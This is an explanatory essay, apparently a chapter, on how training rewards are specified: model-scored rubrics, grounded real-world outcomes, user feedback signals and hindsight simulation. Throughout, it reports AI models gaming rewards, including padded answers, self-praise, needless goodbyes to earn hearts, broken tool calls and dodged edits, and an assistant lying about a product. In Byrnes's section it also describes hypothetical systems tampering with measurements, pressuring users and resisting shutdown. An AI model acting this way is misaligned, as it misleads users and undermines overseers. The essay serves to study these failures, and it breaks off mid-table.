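An overseer who knows that neglected roofs leak can write this down so that it counts in every judgement. A rubric is a list of such requirements, each with a weight, and an answer's score depends on which ones it meets. Teachers mark essays this way, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* traces the idea to educational assessment. In AI training, experts or a language model write a rubric for each prompt. A second model, the verifier, reads each answer and marks every requirement as met or not.

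Rubrics scored by a model extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. To score medical advice, for example, the model only has to check whether the answer contains the items listed in the rubric, not judge whether the advice is good. People can also read a rubric and object to the weight given to an item before training starts, which is hard to do with a reward model.

### From a list to a reward

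Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w is the weight of an item, and g is 1 if the verifier finds that the item is true of the answer and 0 if not. Items with positive weights describe things the answer should do, and items with negative weights describe faults. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −4, and an answer meets the first requirement, misses the second and avoids the fault. Its reward is (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. If it had the fault, its reward would be 5/12, or about 0.42. A blank page gets 4/12 because it doesn't have the fault.

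One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The full correction would be 780 milliequivalents, but giving it all quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the full amount | 5 |
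| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 |
| Explains why to give only part of the amount at first | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 3 |
| Says that the readings mean severe acidosis | 2 |
| Fault: doesn't mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 |

A verifier with little medical knowledge can apply this list because the list contains the right dose.

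Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write rubrics like this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Showing the verifier the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10 worked better than adding up the weights of the criteria an answer met. For comparison, they trained the same model on marks from a judge with no rubric, and separately on marks from a judge with only the reference answer.

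The best rubric method beat the judge with no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 points to 26 would count as 30%. The method's lead over the judge with a reference answer was small. A further experiment, which trained and tested on HealthBench prompts, helps show where the gains come from.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
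|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the total gain, so much of a rubric's value probably comes from the expert knowledge it contains. A single list of general requirements used for every prompt did poorly.

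The HealthBench gain is also weaker evidence than it looks. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A model that had learned to exploit that judge would do well in both. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed right answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

### When the verifier gives credit for what isn't there

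Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rising rubric score can mislead. In a verifier failure, the verifier gives credit for a requirement that the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric failure, the verifier applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

One study of verifier failures trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the requirements the verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

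| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved. Testing the verifier beforehand would have given little warning, because it wrongly credited only about 10% of requirements on the untrained model's medical answers, compared with 5% for the strong verifier. As with other proxies, training moved the model towards answers that the verifier scored wrongly. Models two and four times the size showed the same rise in undeserved credit.

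Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak verifier improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They marked a requirement as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the rubric asked for. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

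Some of the 15–21% may be the panel's own errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared models with human experts on a separate set of answers, the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Such errors matter less for the weak verifier, which matched the experts less well and whose rate rose during training.

A model can also earn credit by praising its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model increasingly claimed to have satisfied the requirements even when it had left out the derivation the prompt asked for. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the model had no differences in rubric score to learn from on those prompts.

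Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately induced reward hacking. They added a bonus to the verifier's score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and kept a second score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the training reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. With a bonus for self-praise, the trained model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below both the same model trained without the bonus (47.4) and the model before training (42.8). The exploit took hold between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. It tended to appear sooner when the feature was correlated with good answers early in training, presumably because training then reinforced both at once.

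Few developers can afford to have three leading models check every stage of training, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a cheaper warning sign. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are under the model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the verifier's own score was still rising, so a developer could have stopped training there. But the panel's score also depends on the rubric, so this sign can't reveal a rubric failure.

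### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model. The three panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the two models' answers differed.

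| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer could be false, padded or beside the point. During training, the share of presence requirements that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance requirements they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

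*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from the same collection that illustrates the problem. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation, and one sentence would answer it. Two of the rubric's 16 requirements call for a brief answer that keeps to the age range, but others call for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two names for the condition, each used at least twice.

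Writing more requirements about faults may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all such items from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model has trouble predicting another model's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. The judges without a rubric also had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for judging medical answers, but they favour the original model. No doctors took part in the comparison.

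*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the same thing against physician-written criteria that were not used in training. To meet these criteria, an answer must get the main decision right for the particular patient. Training on ordinary rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the referral to a doctor should not be buried in text. A model did the scoring here too. The problem also seems to depend on the subject. Two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed sharply in science.

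*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the points for each rubric item. In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that named the wrong dose but did everything else would earn 18 of 23 points, or 0.78, even though the question asked only for the dose. An experiment on 300 clinical cases measured the incentive this creates. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

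The proposed fix groups requirements and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If the formula, the dose and the reason for a partial correction formed one group, the answer with the wrong dose would lose 14 points and score 9/23, or 0.39. Each group also gets a clause naming a fault that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The fix raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but the untrained model scored 54.1. A model trained instead to imitate good answers from the same collection scored higher than the untrained model on those criteria.

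Grouping may also make verifier failures more likely, because the verifier has to judge requirements with several parts. Verifiers often give credit when an answer meets only some of the parts.

Rubrics written by models can have large gaps. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests such rubrics on tasks that have no valid answer, where an honest reply has to say so. On 45 tasks chosen to be difficult, even the best rubric writer produced rubrics that a dishonest answer could exploit 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed a certificate stating what an answer could and couldn't claim were never exploitable. The exact rate means little, because it depends on the method used to check for exploitation. The same rubrics, answers and scores from one writer gave rates of 33%, 67% or 76% under different methods.

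### Changing the rubric during training

A model trained on a fixed rubric can learn one trick and use it at every step. For example, it can open every answer with a tidy summary and earn credit for being "well-organized" regardless of what follows. Yang, Guo and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a random 30–50% of the requirements at each training step. The same shortened rubric applies to all answers to a given prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one requirement then earns credit only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

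Answers to new prompts received two scores, one from the verifier used in training and one from a stronger judge. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score in medicine peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score climbed to 72%. With dropout, the stronger judge's score late in training was up to 3 percentage points higher in medicine and 7 in science, and the verifier gave less undeserved credit. Removing 60% of the requirements did slightly worse than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

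Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 when dropout removed half the requirements. The peaks were nearly the same, so dropout mainly helps developers who don't know exactly when to stop training. Almost every result comes from a single training run.

Some rubrics state one requirement in several ways, which weakens the method. If a requirement appears in three wordings and each has an even chance of removal, the chance that all three are removed is only one in eight. Removing similar requirements as a block raises that chance to one in two, and it raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

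Rubric Dropout mainly addresses verifier failures. It adds no requirements to the rubric, so an error that no requirement covers still doesn't lower the score. Both judges also scored with rubrics, and the study doesn't show whether a judge without one would have preferred the answers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that looks for gaps in a rubric before the trained model can find them. One model writes an answer that meets every requirement but still fails the task. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid requirements. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted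 change.

In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better requirements rather than more of them. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers.

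RubricArmor also used its rubrics to train three small models, which did better than models trained with the rival methods on 13 of 15 measures. Its models led on every measure that corrected for length or formatting, so padding probably doesn't explain the result. But the training prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, so the gains may not carry over to medicine, where rubric failures seem to be worst. The trained models did improve on a hard set of HealthBench questions, though HealthBench's rubrics also put about three-quarters of their weight on whether an answer includes certain content.

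RubricArmor can repair only the faults that its attacker finds and its judge recognises. In the 1980s, a rubric for treating heart attack survivors might well have given credit for suppressing extra heartbeats. An attacker with the medical knowledge of the time would have had no reason to object, because nobody yet knew that the drugs used to suppress them were killing patients.

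## Using measured outcomes in the world as the criterion

Doctors changed their minds about the heart drugs of the 1980s because a trial counted deaths. An AI system could learn directly from such counts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose training on grounded rewards, which are based on events measured in the world rather than on anyone's prior opinion of an action. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. Both have since started companies to build systems that learn this way. Silver's company reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its first round (*Era of Experience*, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's company.

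### The ceiling on a judge's opinion

In RLHF, an expert usually judges a piece of advice or a proposed experiment before anyone has seen the result. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits what a system can learn. If the expert underrates a good strategy, training makes the strategy rarer, and nobody finds out that it works. They suggest that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing predictions, but an agent that only imitated its judges could not get past them.

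A system trained on people's judgements can outperform the people judging it, but it can't learn to take actions whose value they fail to recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37. MONA keeps this limit for the sake of safety, while Silver and Sutton would make the opposite choice.

People can still supply a grounded reward. An expert who reads a cake recipe predicts how the cake will turn out, while someone who eats the cake reports the result. Silver and Sutton would count the eater's report as grounded, along with reports of tiredness after exercise or pain from a headache. Their other signals include exam results, energy use, carbon dioxide levels, profit, visits and likes. Some of these are much better measures than others. A like comes after the action but usually before most of its consequences, so it can reward a flattering answer as easily as a thumbs-up does.

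### Fitting the reward to the user

No single signal suits every request, so Silver and Sutton suggest learning how to combine several. A neural network takes the system's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs the reward. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and developers use this to adjust the network.

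Learning therefore happens at two levels. Let w stand for the settings of the network and r_w for the reward it produces. The system looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current settings, and the developers look for the settings whose policy satisfies the user best:

$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r_w\,], \qquad w^{*} = \arg\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\,\text{satisfaction}\,]$$

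Suppose the fitness reward starts as one point for every thousand steps and two for every hour of sleep. An hour's walk adds about 6,000 steps, so replacing an hour of sleep with a walk gains six points and loses two. The assistant therefore recommends walks at midnight. The user becomes exhausted and complains, and the adjustment raises the value of an hour's sleep to seven points. The assistant now earns more points by letting the user sleep. Nobody had to work out beforehand how many steps an hour of sleep is worth, and a few complaints corrected a reward that the system might use thousands of times.

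Satisfaction is a less reliable guide in the Spanish example. Students in the Turkish mathematics trial didn't notice that the plain chatbot had harmed their learning, and a Spanish learner whose assistant supplied all the answers might be satisfied too. If developers adjusted the reward to please that learner, it would track exam results less closely, even though exam results are the better measure.

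The scheme also lets one user decide what counts as success. That is reasonable when the goal is the user's own fitness. But a shop owner's satisfaction may rise while the staff and neighbours become worse off, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how to combine the views of everyone affected.

### Byrnes's objections

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that such systems are probably coming but thinks the plan for their rewards would fail. Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, and admits to having no good plan either. The objection has three steps.

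The first problem is that a system can improve the signals without achieving the outcomes they are meant to measure. A step count records the movements a tracker registers, so a system could raise it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. It could lengthen sleep by drugging the user. A system with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner, or make copies of itself to earn or steal money that might help later. These tricks follow the same logic as the boat circling in its lagoon, though they require a system with a good deal of power.

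Silver said in a podcast that a system making too many paperclips would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising. Byrnes objects that if signs of distress lower the reward, the system can also gain by suppressing those signs or by pressuring people into giving good feedback. The two levels don't remove this problem. Byrnes imagines a user pressing "good" and "bad" buttons to set the weights on a hundred signals, and calls the possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting rewards something dangerous when a strong enough system pursues it, a cleverer way of choosing among them doesn't help.

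Developers usually train a system, watch what it does, and switch it off and change the reward if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, producing impressive and profitable products, and then to fail suddenly. A system that plans well enough will prepare for the chance that its developers switch it off or edit it, much as someone packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. It might do so by behaving well until nobody can stop it.

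The paint shaker and the pressured user are problems with the criterion. Adding more signals wouldn't fully solve them, because even a reward that covered everything the user cared about would depend on instruments and reports that a system could tamper with. It is harder to establish that every setting is dangerous. Byrnes argues for this by giving examples and challenging readers to write down any reward function and have its loophole pointed out.

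Whether repairs fail also depends on the trained system's goals. Byrnes claims that a system may act on something other than its reward, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug that they would enjoy, so it might change its own reward before any score could correct it. Byrnes also expects systems that learn mostly from experience to lack the social instincts that make most people care about one another, so they would be kind only while kindness benefited them. Byrnes doesn't expect this of today's language models, which inherit many habits from human writing. Both claims could be true even if the criterion were perfect, and a poor criterion might do little harm in a system that wasn't determined to exploit it.

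### The case for gradual correction

Silver and Sutton acknowledge the risks and offer no guarantee against them. Their best answer is that a reward doesn't have to be right at the start if people can correct it in time. People already do this with the goals they set for one another, changing them when somebody games the target or neglects long-term well-being. They add that a system learning from physical events has to wait for those events. A new drug, for example, still needs trials, which take time. These delays would slow the system's improvement and give people time to notice a problem.

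This argument comes close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for a reward under regular review, which required a robot that worked slowly and didn't interfere with the reviews. Waiting for physical results helps with the first condition, but it doesn't slow a system that works on software or sells things online. Silver and Sutton's plan doesn't ensure the second condition, which Byrnes's last step would violate. The reported attack on Hugging Face suggests that interference with reviews isn't only a distant worry.

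Byrnes gives measured outcomes some support in the comments on the essay. A commenter worried that AI researchers trained on approval would produce papers that looked good but didn't work. Byrnes suggested giving people a reward button and telling them not to press it until they were sure they wouldn't regret it. Someone who asks an AI to earn a billion dollars can wait until the money is in the bank before pressing it. People can often judge a result even if they couldn't judge the plan, just as they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

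Rewarding a system for measured outcomes gives it feedback only in hindsight. Rewards are therefore rare, so the method suits only systems that can learn from very few of them. Byrnes thinks it could make a profitable product until the system became able to seize the button that delivers its rewards. He doesn't think it would work for research on AI safety, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct, and a system could earn the reward with convincing arguments even if they were wrong.

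### Hearts on a chatbot's messages

Companies already train on signals from people using their products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's messages. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because it predicted whether new users would come back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The heart is therefore a surrogate for continued use, with the usual weakness that people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

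Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict the hearts that users gave. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts. They then used it as a reward, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of a model on real users.

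| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained hardest for hearts exploited this by saying goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model tended to give proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. The researchers relied on the safety reward to counter this.

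The correlation of 0.95 came from versions that were not trained to earn hearts, so it could not show how the reward would behave once a model was trained to earn them. The researchers limited the goodbyes by giving hearts a smaller weight, but this also removed most of the increase in hearts. They suggest counting a heart in future only if the reply was also helpful. They would like to train for retention or trust instead, but warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a single reply.

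### Edits that programmers keep

Cursor's training signal is closer to an outcome. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what programmers do with its work. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for new faults, and can release a new version about every five hours. In a randomised comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

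Measuring outcomes with real users is attractive because it removes the need to guess how they would react. A simulated programming task can reproduce the computer quite accurately but not the person giving instructions. Jackson and colleagues also found two ways Composer exploited the reward.

- To do its work, Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first threw away examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
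- Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky, because it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. If a kept edit earned 1 point and a rejected one lost 1, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept would score −0.2 on average, and a question would score 0. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

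Both problems came from the way Cursor turned events into numbers. The programmers' reactions were real, but the reward left some of them out.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulated task, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, while a real user with work to do is likely to complain. They describe each attempted hack as effectively a bug report. Their argument is persuasive for faults a programmer notices quickly, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and He and colleagues found that the extra complexity in projects using Cursor lasted longer than the gain in speed. An edit that makes the code harder to maintain can stay in place and count as a success for months. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

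### A laboratory test with a clear answer

Some measurements are much harder to game. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of small proteins designed to bind to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five targets and wrote code to generate shapes that might fit them. Specialised models supplied the chemical sequences and helped choose which designs to make, and OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35, or about 11%, bound to their targets. Eighteen of these were for one target and only one was for another, so a system learning from the test would have had many successful designs to learn from for the first target but very little for the second.

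The test measures whether a protein binds, so a persuasive description can't change the result, and no expert has to judge whether the design looks promising. This is an advantage over scoring designs by computer. In discussing an earlier protein model, OpenAI wrote that gains on computer tests often have limited value because they may not carry over to practical use.

The success rate is harder to interpret than the individual results because it depends on what the laboratory counts as binding and how strictly the team filters its candidates. If the best 50 of the 322 designs had included 20 of the successes, testing only those 50 would have given a rate of 40% with the same model. OpenAI notes that an earlier study of a specialised design program reported higher rates than OpenAI did, and that choices about binding and filtering affect the comparison.

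Whether a protein binds to its target is also a much narrower question than whether a medicine works. Kasanmascheff (2026) points out in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that a protein can attach to its target without changing the target's activity. Researchers would still have to learn how stable the proteins are, what they do in the body and whether they also bind to other things. A system rewarded only for binding might learn to design proteins that stick to almost everything. Binding is a good criterion for an early step in making a drug, but training on it as if it measured patients' health would repeat the mistake of counting extra heartbeats.

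### The cost of waiting for the outcome

A developer could insist on measuring what people actually want, such as whether they are healthier a year later. Suppose that half the people who ask a fitness assistant for help are still exercising after a year, and a new version of the assistant would raise this to 51%. To find out, the developer randomly gives each version to N people. Even if the versions were equally good, the two groups' results would differ by chance. For rates p₁ and p₂, the typical size of that chance difference, the standard error, is

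$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{N}}$$

Researchers usually accept a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. The developer therefore needs

$$N \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 39{,}200$$

people in each group, or nearly 80,000 altogether, and a year to wait. Halving the size of the change multiplies the number of people by four.

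| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.9 million |

An increase of one percentage point is worth detecting, because among a million users it means 10,000 more people exercising. Large companies have enough users for such a test, but measuring rare events also takes large samples. Each version in Meta's trial answered a million prompts, but the result for the version with the smaller weight on hearts was still uncertain, ranging from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, and one user can send many hearts.

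Training can make progress from many results that are each too uncertain for a researcher to rely on. With only 1,000 people in each group, for example, the better fitness assistant would come out ahead about two times in three. But each result takes a year to arrive. A model that changed every five hours, as Composer can, would go through about 1,750 versions in that time, so the result would describe a version that nobody was still using.

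It is also hard to know which action caused the result. If the assistant sends a message every day, 365 messages share one result at the end of the year. Random assignment can show that the messages helped as a set, but not which ones did. The developer could separate the effects of 20 kinds of message by varying them independently among the same people, if those effects roughly add up. But even if none of the 20 made any difference, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would, on average, wrongly identify one as having an effect.

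Large harms are easier to detect than small ones. The heart trial needed about 730 patients in each group because the drugs raised the share who died from about 3% to nearly 8%. Had they raised it from 3% to 3.5%, the trial would have needed about 20,000 patients in each group by the same calculation, and a trial of the original size would very probably have missed the harm. That smaller increase would still mean 5,000 extra deaths among a million patients, and a system rewarded for the trial's result could have gone on prescribing the drugs.

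For some goals, no sample is large enough to show what effect the agent had. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working against global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. The measurement is accurate and hard to dispute, but there is only one atmosphere, and everyone else's emissions affect it too. Researchers would need a model to estimate what the levels would have been if the agent had acted differently.

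## Judging actions by simulated consequences

A simulator takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next. It can rerun the same ten years with one decision changed, which is impossible with the real atmosphere. If its predictions are good, a developer can score an action today by effects that would take years to arrive, without anyone getting hurt if the action turns out badly.

This would allow several measurements that are impractical in the real world. A developer could measure the effect of one of a fitness assistant's 365 messages by rerunning the simulated year without it. Training could also compare several energy policies from the same starting point, as it compares several answers to the same prompt.

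A simulator predicts events but doesn't evaluate them. Even perfect forecasts of an emissions plan's effects wouldn't settle a disagreement about the plan between a miner and a coastal homeowner, so someone still has to judge whether the outcome is good.

### Letting the judge see what happened

The television assistant described earlier learned to lie because customers rated it before they knew what they had bought. That is foresight feedback, since the rating depends on what the customer expects. Liang and colleagues replace it with hindsight feedback, using a simulated outcome so that nobody has to buy a television and wait. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), has four steps:

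1. The assistant, which can see the product table, advises a user who can't.
2. A language model playing the user decides which product to buy, or buys nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what follows from an action, produces the outcome. For example, the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator judges the assistant, knowing both the conversation and the outcome.

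Training then works as in RLHF. In the experiments, the evaluator compared the assistants of two shops and chose the better one.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing, which scores 0 on the formula given earlier. If the assistant claims that the cheapest set has 8K and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the customer expects a score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. Foresight feedback therefore rewards the lie. Hindsight feedback takes into account that the set lacks 8K, so the purchase scores −1, which is lower than the 0 for honesty.

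In general, let s be the true state of the world, such as the features of each television, and let U(s) be how well the customer does. The two kinds of feedback then estimate

$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[\,U(s)\,] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[\,U(s)\,]$$

where b is what the customer believes after the conversation and w is what the world model predicts. Advice can change b. It can't change w if the world model never reads the conversation, and Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt for this reason. Advice can still affect the score by changing what the customer buys, as it should.

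The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it wrongly reported 8K in a fifth of simulations, the lie would score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than honesty. The lie would have a positive average score only if the world model were wrong more than half the time.

### Where false hopes can still pay

According to the argument, the assistant can't influence the simulated outcome. But the evaluator also reads the conversation, so the assistant could still influence the rating. Charm probably won't make up for a television without the one feature the customer needed. Being slightly fitter after a year is a more ambiguous result, so a flattering assistant might get a better rating for it than a blunt one.

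The evaluator may also see too little of the outcome. In most of the experiments it learned only about the product the customer bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the trained assistant mentioned only the \$950 one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the evaluator couldn't tell from the outcome that the customer had overpaid by \$180. A simulator could fix this by also showing what would have happened with the other dishwashers.

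A harder problem is that many kinds of advice affect the outcome directly. A television has the same resolution whatever the assistant says about it, so the world model doesn't need the conversation as input. To predict the results of a business plan, it does need the plan, and confident forecasts in the plan might bias its prediction, just as they might bias a person's. A designer could give the model only the planned actions, such as prices, orders and staff hours, without the claims about how well they will work. That seems feasible for a shop, but it would be much harder for a tutor or a therapist, because their actions consist of what they say.

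Liang and colleagues add that an assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the user. But the assistant can still benefit from them. If the world model always wrongly represents a certain television as having 8K, an assistant gets full marks for recommending that television to everyone who wants 8K.

### What the experiment found

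Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on advice about products, restaurants and online courses. Each task offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistants were two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the world model and the evaluator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the marketplace, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

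| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet the ratings were almost perfect. Hindsight lowered the ratings and made the true result positive. The weaker world model did nearly as well as the stronger one, which fits the argument about its errors. The results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern.

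Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for the marketplace task and randomly assigned each to a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose to keep or return it. Finally, all participants gave a second rating.

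| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
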